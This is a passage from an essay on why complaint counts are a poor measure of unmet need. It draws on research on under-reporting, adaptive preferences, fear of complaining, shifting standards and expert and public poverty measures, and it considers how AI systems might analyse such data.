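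In New York, areas with more recorded incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates. A low count was therefore a poor sign of under-reporting, though some earlier researchers had treated it as one by assuming that problems occur equally often everywhere. Extra inspectors sent to the areas with the fewest reports would often have gone to the wrong places.

In Chicago, the researchers analysed about 949,000 requests to the city's transport and water departments. People reported open fire hydrants fastest, and reporting speed again varied a great deal between neighbourhoods. As in New York, denser areas reported faster and areas with more Black residents reported more slowly, but some other social patterns were different. An AI system would therefore have to estimate reporting rates separately for each city, and probably again every few years.

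Tropical Storm Isaias provided a good test of the method's predicted reporting delays. The parks department received 15,266 requests on 4 August 2020, the day the storm hit New York, instead of the usual 200 or so. Most of the damage happened within a few hours, so the researchers knew roughly how long each report had taken. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, predicted and actual delays agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect). For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method can therefore compare neighbourhoods or types of problem, but it can't reliably estimate when a particular tree fell.

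A bigger limitation for studying moral grievances is that the method requires several strangers to come across the same problem and report it separately. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't easily handle private problems like bed bugs in a flat, where the possible reporters are likely to talk to each other. A cold flat is private in the same way. If the boiler serves a whole building, the tenants may agree that one of them will write to the landlord, and the lack of repeat reports wouldn't show how much they mind. The method also doesn't suit an insult from a police officer, which happens once, to one person. It would work better for factory fumes or a polluted river, which thousands of people can notice independently.

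### What language models can do with complaints

Many agencies don't record which complaints concern the same incident, and Liu and colleagues mention automatic matching as a way to apply their method there. A language model could do this matching, for example by working out that "tree down by the school" and "huge branch blocking Oak Street" describe one event. But each repeat it missed would add a nonexistent fault to the count and make residents seem slower to report.

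Agencies also want to know what complaints are about. In 2025, Konstantinos Roumeliotis and colleagues had 14 language models sort complaints that Americans had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, into five financial categories without being given any examples. They stress that such categories overlap. For instance, a complaint that a debt collector reported a false debt to a credit agency fits equally well under debt collection and credit reporting. The British government reported the same year that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish public consultation into themes, with results nearly identical to those of officials.

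Checking whether a model sorts complaints as officials do is a reasonable test for office work. If the results are used to measure trends, the sorting must also stay consistent from year to year. As with conflict events, an agency that changes its model or instructions would have to re-sort the old complaints before comparing years.

Sorting complaints by topic also discards much of their content. A model could keep more of it by extracting the harm each writer describes, the person or institution she blames and the remedy she wants, which correspond to naming, blaming and claiming. If letters about cold flats double, it would help to know whether more tenants are cold or whether tenants who used to blame the winter now blame their landlords.

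Older software searched for grievances by counting words. The Grievance Dictionary, which Isabelle van der Vegt and colleagues published in 2021, sorts words into 22 categories such as desperation, loneliness and weaponry. They built it to help assess threats of violence, and it would be a bad way to find people with good reason to complain. A tenant who writes politely that her son coughs all night uses hardly any of its words. A language model can identify the complaint in her letter, but not what she left out. For example, she won't mention that the landlord laughed at her if she thinks the housing office only cares about boilers.

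People also now use AI to write complaints. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that by late 2024 roughly 18% of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was written with AI help. Someone who finds official letters difficult can now produce a good one in a minute, so some people are surely more likely to report a grievance than before, though nobody knows by how much. A bank could get more complaints every year while treating its customers better, which makes trends in complaint numbers very hard to interpret while this change is under way. In the long run, the records may become more representative if AI most helps the people who used to find complaining hardest.

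### Felt inequality and measured inequality

Even a complete record of grievances would show only who feels wronged, which can be quite different from who is worse off. Research on inequality between groups gives some idea of how much the two can differ.

Michael Kraus and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American adults for a 2019 article on the wealth of Black and white families. On average, respondents thought a Black family had about $90 for every $100 a white family had, but the real figure was nearer $10. In a 2017 study by some of the same researchers, both Black and white Americans overestimated how equal the two groups had become. People who believe a gap has almost closed have little reason to complain about it, so this disadvantage would produce fewer grievances than its size suggests.

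Arnim Langer and Kristien Smedts likewise reported in 2013 that survey answers from African countries were only weakly related to measures of how well off ethnic groups actually were. In a 2018 study of many countries, Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman found that most people had little idea how unequal their own country was. The amount of conflict people reported between rich and poor was strongly associated with the inequality they perceived, but not with the actual level. This suggests that counts of conflicts and complaints will follow beliefs about inequality more closely than inequality itself. For example, a newspaper series on executive pay could raise both counts even if incomes hardly changed that year.

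People's fears can reflect dangers that a crime statistic leaves out. Men made up about 80% of the world's homicide victims in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division, yet in countries with data for 2021 to 2025, an average of 61% of women felt safe walking alone near home after dark, compared with 73% of men. The report points to rape, robbery and harassment, which a homicide rate doesn't count. The survey question also leaves out a danger to women, because it covers only walking outside after dark, and a partner or relative killed almost 60% of the women who were intentionally killed in 2024.

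An AI system could compare complaint records with statistics on disadvantage to find groups where the two disagree. A group that is badly off by every available statistic but hardly ever complains deserves an early visit from an investigator, because its members may not know how they compare with others, may see nothing wrong with their situation, or may have nobody safe to tell. A group that complains a lot without any measured disadvantage also deserves an early visit, because its complaints may be unwarranted or the statistics may be missing something its members know.

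## Does a fall in complaints mean that a problem has been solved?

A city that received 1,000 complaints about cold flats last winter and 400 this winter may have repaired a lot of boilers, but its tenants may also have got used to the cold or learned that landlords evict people who complain. Correcting for how quickly people report problems would not reveal that tenants had got used to the cold, since someone who thinks a cold flat is normal has nothing to report. Complaints may also rise in a winter when every flat is warmer than before, if tenants who used to put up with 15 degrees now expect 20.

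### People who stop seeing a problem

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has collected the best-known examples of people who are badly off but say they are fine. In one, a public health institute surveyed villagers in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine (Lal and Seal, 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). The philosopher Martha Nussbaum retells the example, with figures, in *Women and Human Development*. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 45.6% of widowers. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows in India tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition.

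Sen concludes that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction than their condition warrants. If a doctor in a village with equal numbers of widows and widowers visited only those who said they were unwell, about 95% of the visits would go to the widowers. Nussbaum adds that widowers' reports of ill health may also be distorted, because a man used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented after his wife dies.

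The gap is very large, but it doesn't prove that the widows had adapted. The figures don't compare each person's answer with a medical examination. Widowers could also remarry much more easily than widows, so the men who hadn't remarried may have been older or sicker than average.

Sen's other example, from *Health* (2002), compares whole states. Sen contrasts a patient's own "internal" view of her health with a doctor's "external" view. In Kerala, in southern India, people lived to about 74 and nearly all young people could read. Kerala also had by far the highest rate of reported illness of any Indian state, even among people of the same age. Bihar, where schools and clinics were poor and lives were much shorter, had the lowest. Americans reported even higher rates of each disease than Keralans did. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three places and the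 United States the least healthy. Sen thinks people with more education and better clinics are better at recognising when they have a treatable illness.

The ranking of Indian states by reported illness has been very stable. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) reviewed the national surveys from 1953 to 2014 and found that Kerala, Punjab and West Bengal consistently reported much more illness than average, while Bihar, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh reported much less.

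Comparisons between individuals in India, however, show that people with less schooling report more illness, the opposite of what we would expect if disadvantage made people less aware of it. *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) found this in large national surveys. As Srinivasan and colleagues summarise the results, the odds that someone with no education reported being sick in the previous 15 days were about 2.5 times as high as for someone educated beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues' own analysis of the 2014 survey also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

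The evidence on wealth is less consistent. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although they live longer. T. R. Dilip's 2002 study of Kerala found that people in the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest. But spending is a poor measure of wealth here, because a family that has just paid a hospital bill will look richer than it is.

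The results on education don't refute Sen, because people without schooling could be so much sicker that they report more illness even while overlooking much of it. Suppose 30 of every 100 people without schooling are ill and 15 report it, while 10 of every 100 graduates are ill and nine report it. The survey then records more illness among the people without schooling, but it misses half of their cases.

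Measuring how much self-reports miss requires examining the people who gave them. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared survey answers with diagnostic tests of the same people and found that the answers substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. This doesn't show that people had accepted their illness either, since high blood pressure often has no symptoms to report. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) comes closer by checking older people's ratings of their own health against objective indicators of disability and illness. It found that where a woman lives generally has a significant effect on how she perceives her health.

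People in different places therefore probably apply different standards to similar conditions, but the claim that the worst-off usually complain least is too strong. An AI system that used complaints to compare Kerala with Bihar would make a serious mistake, though it might make a smaller one if it compared two groups of neighbours.

### Adapting to what one can get

A preference is adaptive if it has shrunk to fit what a person can hope to get. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. On Nussbaum's reading of Elster, the fox's change of mind is suspect because the fox neither controlled it nor was aware of it. A person who deliberately trains herself to want less has not formed an adaptive preference in Elster's sense.

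Nussbaum thinks this definition covers both too much and too little. It covers her giving up a childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world, which she sees nothing wrong with. It also misses many of the women she is concerned about, because they never wanted what they lacked. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she spoke to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not considered themselves malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

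This village would have made almost no complaints before the programme and many more after it, while the women were starting to keep flies off their food and wash more often. A measure that treated complaints as problems would have scored the programme as a failure.

Nussbaum writes that these women had to see both that their situation was bad and that they were citizens with a right to something better. Vasanti, her example, had taken only the first step. She always thought her husband's violence was bad, but for years she regarded it as part of a woman's lot. She had named the harm, but had not yet blamed anyone in the sense that leads to a complaint.

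Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that acute inequalities often survive because the people who lose from them accept them as legitimate. He calls it a "serious error" to treat an absence of protest as evidence that there is no inequality.

Psychologists have tested a stronger claim, that disadvantaged people defend an unequal system even more than its beneficiaries do. The idea comes from system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. In this theory, people want to believe that their society is fair, and those who do badly in it may feel more need to justify their position. In 2003 Jost and colleagues reported some evidence for the claim from American surveys. For example, low-income respondents were more willing than others to limit the right of citizens and the press to criticise the government.

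Mark Brandt tested the claim on a much larger scale in 2013, with survey data on 151,794 people from the United States and many other countries. He mostly found either no relationship between status and belief in the system's legitimacy or, contrary to the claim, more confidence in the system among people of higher status. So an analyst shouldn't assume that disadvantaged people usually defend the arrangements that disadvantage them, though they sometimes do. Brandt's result is compatible with what Nussbaum saw, because villagers can accept dirty water without thinking that their government is legitimate.

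### Who may say that someone has adapted?

Nussbaum's critics worry that outsiders call a preference adaptive when they just don't understand it. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues this about Jayamma, another of Nussbaum's examples. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln and didn't protest that women there earned less than men for heavier work. Nussbaum suggests that she lacked a sense that this was wrong, but nobody had asked her what she thought her rights were. Baber replies that Jayamma had looked at what happened to other women like her, concluded correctly that she couldn't get a better job, and saw no point in also being miserable about it.

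Baber distinguishes desires from preferences. She thinks Nussbaum understands a desire as a craving that a person feels, whereas a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another given adequate information. Jayamma could prefer a better job without yearning for one, because she would take it if someone offered it. On this view, the women in Andhra Pradesh had preferred clean water all along, and they needed the programme to inform them about their options.

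Baber and Nussbaum disagree about these women's state of mind, but neither takes their silence as a sign that they were well off. Baber's account also suggests that an investigator can test whether people are content with what they have by offering them an alternative and seeing how many take it.

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should secure capabilities, meaning real opportunities, and leave people free not to use them. A woman with enough food may still choose to fast. Nussbaum also gives weight to what people want after they have tried both ways of living, and notes that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not have chosen to go back. Their preference is decent evidence that the programme helped them, though people can also learn from a programme what they are expected to tell visitors.

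Kitcher's approach avoids some of the difficulty because it doesn't require an outsider to decide which preferences are false. In his examples of false consciousness, women were content to see themselves as guardians of the home, and gay people regretted what they had learned to call their depraved tendencies. His remedy is collective review and voluntary experiments, so nobody has to tell a contented housewife that she is deluded. If other women enter a profession and flourish, she can draw her own conclusions and may still prefer to stay at home.

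The weakness of this reply is that an experiment needs volunteers, and the places with the least complaint may be those where people would suffer most for volunteering. A woman whose family would disown her for taking a job might well refuse one she would love. If only three women in a town of 20,000 apply, an AI system shouldn't infer that the rest have considered the matter and decided against it.

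### People who are afraid to complain

The woman whose family would disown her may know exactly what she wants. Nussbaum observes that women living under oppression often tell people they trust something very different from what they say in public. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he argues that it can hide widespread discontent from the government and even from the discontented, since each of them sees the others appear to support the system.

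Kuran had earlier used a simple model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. He imagines ten people who will each openly oppose the government once a large enough share of the ten already does. One person will do it alone, two will join at 20%, and the other seven will join at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. At first only one person protests, because 10% is not enough for anyone else. But if one of the two people at 20% becomes slightly bolder and will act at 10%, she joins the first person. That brings in the other person at 20%, then the person at 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

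Someone who counted open opponents the day before would have found one in ten, just as if the other nine had been perfectly happy. Kuran cites a poll taken after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

Researchers can detect some concealed opinions with a list experiment. They give half the people in a survey three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, then about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer to it.

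Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to measure support for the Communist Party in China. More than 90% of people said they supported the party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at between 50% and 70%. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues found in 2015 that list experiments put support for Vladimir Putin at around 80%, within ten percentage points of the direct answers. Fear therefore distorts answers more in some places than in others, so analysts can't apply one correction everywhere.

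### What happened when officials were judged by complaints

China's petition system shows how an indicator can make suppression worse. Citizens can take grievances about land seizures, unpaid wages or corrupt officials to petition offices at every level of government, and many who fail locally travel to Beijing. For years the central authorities ranked provinces by how many "abnormal" petitions their residents brought to Beijing, and lower levels of government set their own targets. A local leader whose residents petitioned too often could lose a bonus or a promotion.

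This probably seemed reasonable, since a well-run county should have fewer angry residents. But returning seized land is expensive and may require a county leader to confront his own allies, whereas intercepting petitioners costs little. Local governments stationed staff in Beijing to stop petitioners and take them home. In 2009 Human Rights Watch documented "black jails", unofficial places such as hostels where guards held petitioners, sometimes for weeks, before sending them back.

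Officials could also improve their figures after a petition had arrived. In 2015 a court sentenced Xu Jie, a former deputy head of the national petition bureau, to 13 years in prison for taking bribes, partly in return for altering petition data. In a survey published in the mid-2000s, the scholar Yu Jianrong found that only about 0.2% of petitioners had got their problem resolved.

In 2013 the national bureau opened an online petition system and stopped ranking provinces by petition numbers, which removed one incentive to intercept petitioners. Rights groups have continued to report interceptions. In 2014 the bureau told higher offices not to accept petitions that had skipped the local level. A fall in petitions to Beijing after that could mean that counties treated people better, that people petitioned online, or that officials in Beijing turned them away.

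Beijing's city government has tried a different indicator, based on how local offices handle complaints. Residents can call the 12345 hotline about anything from a blocked drain to a missing lift, and the city sends the complaint to the responsible office. Since 2019 it has ranked more than 300 subdistricts and townships every month by how often staff contacted the caller, solved the problem and left the caller satisfied. The rankings are based on follow-up contact with the callers.

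According to the city, the share of complaints resolved rose from 53% at the start of 2019 to about 95% in 2023, and satisfaction rose from 65% to about 96%. Over roughly the same period, annual calls tripled from about 7 million to more than 21 million. This increase may be partly a sign of success, because people are more likely to call a hotline that gets drains unblocked. Under the old petition ranking, it would have looked like a serious failure.

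The political scientist Martin Dimitrov makes a similar argument about communist Bulgaria. He links a decline in complaints in the regime's last years to people losing trust that the government would respond.

Scoring an official on whether complaints are resolved, instead of on how many he receives, gives him a reason to fix the drain, but he still has some incentive to cheat. He usually knows who called and can press her for a favourable answer, which she may give because she will need his help again. He may also spend his time on drains, which he can fix in a day, and neglect a land dispute that would take years. And since people who never call don't affect his score, an AI system with access only to the hotline's results would learn nothing about them. A resident takes a much bigger risk by complaining that the police beat her son than by complaining about a drain, so high satisfaction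 with drain repairs is weak evidence of how the city handles riskier complaints.

### Standards that rise as problems shrink

Even if nobody is afraid to complain or has given up complaining, complaints may not fall when conditions improve, because people start to object to things they used to overlook. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., *Science*, 2018) demonstrates one way this can happen.

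In the basic experiment, people looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue or not. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. The share of dots from the blue end stayed at 50% for some participants and gradually fell to 6% for others. As blue dots became rarer, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This also happened when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told participants to be consistent and offered them money for it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants applied "blue" to a narrower range of dots.

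The researchers then replaced the dots with 800 computer-generated faces ranging from very threatening to not threatening. As threatening faces became rare, participants called more of the mild ones threatening. In another experiment, people acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became less frequent, they rejected ambiguous ones that they would previously have approved.

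Widening the definition of a problem could hide a large improvement. Suppose a housing office reads 1,000 letters a year. In the first year, 300 describe landlords who threaten tenants and 100 describe landlords who are merely rude, and the staff record only the threats as harassment. Ten years later, 100 letters describe threats and 200 describe rudeness, and the staff record both. They report 300 cases of harassment in both years, although threats have fallen by two-thirds.

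These experiments were short and the participants had nothing at stake, so they don't show how far standards shift in a real society over decades. The psychologist Nick Haslam has argued that concepts in his own field, such as abuse, bullying and trauma, similarly expanded from the late twentieth century to cover milder cases. His evidence comes from how researchers used the words, and it doesn't show that the concepts expanded because cases became rarer. People may also have expanded them because they learned more about what hurts others.

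Widening the definition of a wrong may itself be moral progress. In England, a husband could not generally be convicted of raping his wife until the House of Lords ended that immunity in 1991. This change could only increase the number of recorded rapes, and an analyst who adjusted the figures back to the earlier definition would have removed the improvement from her data. When standards rise, analysts need to report the trend under both the old and new definitions.

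A language model that reads each complaint in a separate session wouldn't widen its categories in the same way, because it can't be influenced by how common threats were in the previous thousand. But models often read many cases together, or get a few labelled examples first. Tony Zhao and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, favoured whichever label was most common among the examples in its instructions. As threats became rarer in the examples, a model with this bias would tend to recognise a smaller share of them, which is the reverse of what Levari's participants did, and it would exaggerate the improvement.

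GPT-3 is very old, and current models may not share its bias. A team could easily check this by giving a model the same 100 borderline letters after a batch with many serious threats and again after a batch with few, then comparing its answers. A model can also pick up the human shift indirectly, through its training labels. If a city retrains its system every year on labels from its own staff, the system will start to label rudeness as harassment in the same year the staff do.

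### Declining happiness among women

Changing expectations may also explain why reported happiness doesn't always rise with opportunity. *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness* (2009), by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, relies mainly on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since 1972 whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In the 1970s women reported being somewhat happier than men. By the mid-2000s that advantage had disappeared and may have reversed, even though women's wages, education and control over having children had all improved. Stevenson and Wolfers found that women's happiness also fell relative to men's in several European countries.

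They discuss several explanations without settling on one. Women may have started comparing themselves with men instead of with other women, which made the same salary more disappointing. Women may also have been judging their lives by more things, with careers added to families. Women in the 1970s may have felt obliged to say they were happy, in which case the later answers are just more honest. Men may also have gained more from the changes than people assume, or something unrelated may have made women's lives worse.

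The survey answers are identical in all three cases, but an analyst would want to treat the cases very differently. If women became more honest, their happiness may not have fallen. If they raised their expectations, they may feel worse because they now recognise unfairness that their mothers accepted, and most supporters of women's equality would still prefer the later situation. If their lives actually got worse, something needs fixing.

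The decline itself is not completely certain. Chris Herbst reported in 2011 that men's life satisfaction fell about as much as women's between 1985 and 2005 in another American survey. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that three-point happiness scales rarely justify conclusions about averages, because nobody knows how far apart "pretty happy" and "very happy" are. They could reverse many well-known findings by choosing different but plausible distances.

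### Telling relief from silence

Separating these explanations requires data from outside the complaint system, starting with a measurement of the condition itself. For cold flats this is simple, because a city can put thermometers in a random sample of homes, including those of people who have never complained. But the Indian health surveys show how easily such measurements can be lost. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that early surveys counted people as ill if they had been confined to bed or unable to carry on with normal activities, which others could observe. Later surveys counted any deviation from a state of physical or mental well-being, which depends on what a person considers normal.

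The city also needs to know what tenants would say if they could complain safely. It could run a list experiment, or have an independent organisation interview tenants without their landlords finding out. Records of evictions and rent increases after complaints would also help. If 2% of tenants lose their homes in a normal year but 15% do in the year after complaining, fear is a good explanation for why tenants stay silent.

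Researchers can detect a change in standards by asking people to judge a fixed example as well as their own lives. Gary King and colleagues did this in 2004 with short descriptions of imaginary people, known as anchoring vignettes. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. Chinese respondents claimed more say than Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades. The researchers also asked how much say an imaginary man had who has no clean water, can't vote and suffers in silence. More than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how people used the scale, Mexicans ranked higher than Chinese respondents.

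Together, these measurements would let an AI system distinguish the main possibilities for the flats. For the fixed example, tenants rate the same description of a flat at 16 degrees every year.

| What has happened | Measured temperature | Grievances that tenants express in safety | Rating of the flat at 16 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords repaired the heating | Higher | Fewer | About the same |
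| Tenants got used to the cold | About the same | Fewer | More acceptable than before |
| Tenants became afraid | About the same | As many as before | About the same |
| Tenants came to expect more | Higher | As many as before, or more | Less acceptable than before |

In real cases, complaints will often fall for more than one reason. Landlords might repair half the flats and frighten the tenants in the rest out of complaining, and the city-wide averages would then look like a modest success. The system would need to compare the measurements building by building to detect this.

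It would also have to follow people, not just addresses, because the landlord of a warm flat with a contented tenant may have evicted the family that complained.

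## Can unmet need be measured without deciding how people should live?

A city can use thermometers to find cold flats that nobody complains about, but it still has to decide how warm a flat ought to be. The World Health Organization recommends at least 18°C in cold weather, because colder homes make heart and lung disease more likely. A city that counts every colder flat as an unmet need has chosen a standard that gives priority to health. Few people would object to that, but other standards of need depend on much more disputed views about how people should live.

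### Why needs look firmer than wishes

Many needs depend on a purpose that a person could give up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn, but she no longer needs one if she decides to stay indoors. In *Claims of Need* (1985), the best-known account of needs, the philosopher David Wiggins argued that some needs don't depend on an optional purpose. A person needs something in this stronger sense if, given how the world works, she will suffer harm without it.

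What a person wants depends on what she knows and believes, but a diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. A measure of need could therefore identify people whom a count of complaints would miss because they have come to want less as a result of their circumstances.

Colton argues in *To Have a Need* that Wiggins's analysis is inadequate and that people also need what reduces danger. A child needs a measles vaccine, for instance, even if she would probably stay healthy without it. This seems right, but anyone counting unmet needs then has to decide what harm is and how much danger is acceptable.

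Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to define harm without assuming a particular view of the good life. In *Physical Health and Autonomy* (1991), a chapter of their book *A Theory of Human Need*, they describe serious harm as a fundamental and lasting impairment of a person's ability to take part in social life. A nun and a stockbroker want different lives, but neither can pursue hers if she is too ill to get up or has no say in what she does. Doyal and Gough conclude that everyone needs physical health and autonomy. The New Economics Foundation's *Basic human needs* (2014) explains that Gough divides autonomy into the ability to act and participate, and the ability to reflect critically on one's conditions.

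Health and autonomy are too general to count directly, so Doyal and Gough list eleven "intermediate needs" that people everywhere must meet to have them, including clean water and nutritious food, protective housing, physical security, appropriate education, and safe birth control and childbearing. Gough adds that needs can be fully met and cannot replace each other. Someone can have enough water, and more water does not make up for having no school. Because needs can be fully met, they are easier to measure against a fixed goal, and a count of people without enough water could in principle reach zero. Dewey, by contrast, thought that satisfying one want always produces another.

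However, the theory takes a side on how people should live. In some communities, elders arrange marriages and treat questioning custom as a fault. If critical reflection is a basic need, these communities fail to meet it, whatever their members say. Doyal and Gough would accept this, since they reject the view that each culture sets its own standard.

Most people seem to use the word "need" more loosely than Doyal and Gough do. *Broad, subjective, relative* reports three studies in which most ordinary speakers treated basic needs as at least partly subjective and relative. Some also applied the term to what a person requires to flourish, not just to live decently. Philosophers can use a stricter definition, but if an AI system asked people whether their basic needs were met, the answers would reflect those people's own definitions.

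### What a society needs

If morality exists to help people live together, perhaps the needs that matter are those of the whole society. Copp (1995) argues in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* that any society needs a shared moral code so that its members can live together successfully. In his theory, a code is justified if it would be rational for the society to choose it. The society's needs include a continuing population, internal harmony, cooperation among its members and peaceful relations with its neighbours. Copp accepts in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* that this makes morality relative to societies, but argues that some acts can still be simply wrong.

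These needs look measurable because governments already record births, crimes and wars, but a society can meet one of its needs at its members' expense. In 1966 Romania's communist government, which wanted a larger population, banned most abortions and made contraceptives very hard to get. The average number of children per woman rose from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year. By the time the government fell in December 1989, about 10,000 women had died from unsafe abortions. The new government lifted the ban immediately, and the maternal death rate fell by almost half in 1990. An AI system that measured only whether Romania was replacing its population would have scored the ban as a success.

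Copp can reply that a society also needs its members to cooperate, so it would be irrational to choose a code that treats half of them this badly. But this works only if the people it mistreats can make trouble, which is the same weakness that makes conflict a poor indicator. Copp also thinks morality should help people meet their own needs. Each person's needs then matter separately, so somebody has to decide what a person needs. Experts, the public and the person herself have each made this decision, with different results.

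### Leaving the decision to experts

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) is the most widely used expert measure of unmet need. The UN Development Programme publishes it with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre. According to UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025), the index covers ten possible deprivations in three areas, each of which has a third of the total weight:

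- **Health:** someone in the household is undernourished, or a child has died in the past five years (1/6 each).
- **Education:** nobody has completed six years of school, or a school-age child is not attending (1/6 each).
- **Standard of living:** the household lacks electricity, decent sanitation, safe water nearby, adequate housing, clean cooking fuel or basic possessions (1/18 each).

A household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations, and everyone in a household that scores at least one third counts as poor. In one of UNDP's examples, a family has lost a child and cooks with wood or another solid fuel. It scores 1/6 + 1/18, or about 22%, so it isn't poor by this definition, although UNDP would class it as vulnerable to poverty.

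The index for a country is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average score of those poor people:

MPI = H × A

If 4 of 10 people are poor and they lack half of the weighted items on average, the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Because the index multiplies these two numbers, it can fall when a poor family gets electricity, even if the family is still poor. A country can also have a higher index than one where a larger share of people are poor. *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47.2% of people are poor in Tanzania and 45.1% in Senegal. Poor people in Senegal lack more of the weighted items on average (50.2% against 46.9%), so Senegal has the higher index, 0.226 against 0.221.

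Choosing the weights takes a judgment that no survey can supply. Alkire and colleagues justify equal weights on the grounds that the three areas are of "roughly equal normative importance" from a policy perspective. This is a sensible starting point, but other weights would change who counts as poor. A family in which no adult finished six years of school and a child isn't attending scores 1/3 and counts as poor. A second family, with no electricity, decent toilet, safe water, solid floor or clean fuel, scores about 28%, so it doesn't. If experts gave living standards half the total weight and divided the rest equally between health and education, the second family would score about 42% and count as poor, while the first would score 25% and no longer count.

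The index also treats a household as a unit. If a husband finished six years of school, his wife doesn't count as lacking schooling even if she never went. Alkire and colleagues acknowledge that this method hides differences inside the home, but say the available data required it. None of the ten items measures whether a person can make her own decisions, although autonomy is one of the two basic needs in Doyal and Gough's theory.

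UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) found that 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9%, were poor. The number of poor people had risen for the first time since the index began in 2010. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) puts the increase at 51.5 million. Of that, 15.8 million came from updating population estimates in 95 countries that had no new survey. The rest came from a mix of actual changes in poverty, population changes and differences in what the surveys covered.

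In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell but the number rose, because the population grew faster than the poverty rate declined. Anyone who measures progress as problem-solving has to decide which figure to use. If a country's population grows from 10 million to 15 million while the number of people in poverty rises from 4 million to 5 million, the poverty rate falls from 40% to 33%. The rate is probably better for judging how well the country's institutions work, and the number is better for judging how much deprivation remains.

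Still, some of the index's standards are hard to dispute. Someone who thinks education deserves less weight will probably agree that a child's death is bad. It would also be hard to attribute Eswatini's fall in poverty from 38.7% to 8.0% over 15 years to the choice of weights. The experts' choices matter most when changes are small or when one kind of deprivation falls while another rises.

### Leaving the decision to the public

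In 1983 Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley tried to let the public, rather than experts, decide what counts as a necessity. For a British television series called *Breadline Britain*, they had a polling company show people 35 items and ask which ones every adult should be able to afford. Any item that at least half of them chose counted as a necessity, and 26 items passed. About 97% chose heating for the living areas of a home and 51% chose a television, but 43% chose a telephone.

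The survey then asked people which necessities they lacked, and whether this was because they didn't want them or couldn't afford them. Only people who couldn't afford an item counted as deprived of it, so a vegetarian who never bought a weekly roast did not. Mack and Lansley counted people as poor if they lacked three or more necessities because they couldn't afford them. In *Poor Britain* (1985), they estimated that about 7.5 million people, or one in seven, were poor by this measure.

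This method has an advantage over the experts' list because it lets people count parts of social life as necessities. A majority in 1983 thought everyone should be able to afford presents for family or friends once a year, although nobody needs them to survive. Mack and Lansley also found that people of different classes, ages and political parties largely agreed about what was necessary, so the majority was not simply imposing one group's taste.

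But experts still wrote the list and set the threshold at three items, and majority opinion can change. The share of people who considered a week's holiday away from home a necessity fell from 63% in 1983 to 42% in 2012. Families who couldn't afford a holiday therefore no longer counted as deprived of a necessity, even if they minded just as much. An AI system that updated its list with public opinion would report less unmet need partly because the public had become less generous. If it never updated the list, it would leave out things that have since become necessities, such as a telephone.

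A majority can also overlook needs that few people have. Most people don't need a wheelchair ramp or kosher food, so a single national list will probably leave out both. Björn Halleröd proposed in 1995 that researchers drop the 50% cutoff and weight each item by the share of people who call it necessary. An item then no longer drops off the list when its support falls from 51% to 49%, but the ramp still gets a low weight.

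### Asking the person concerned

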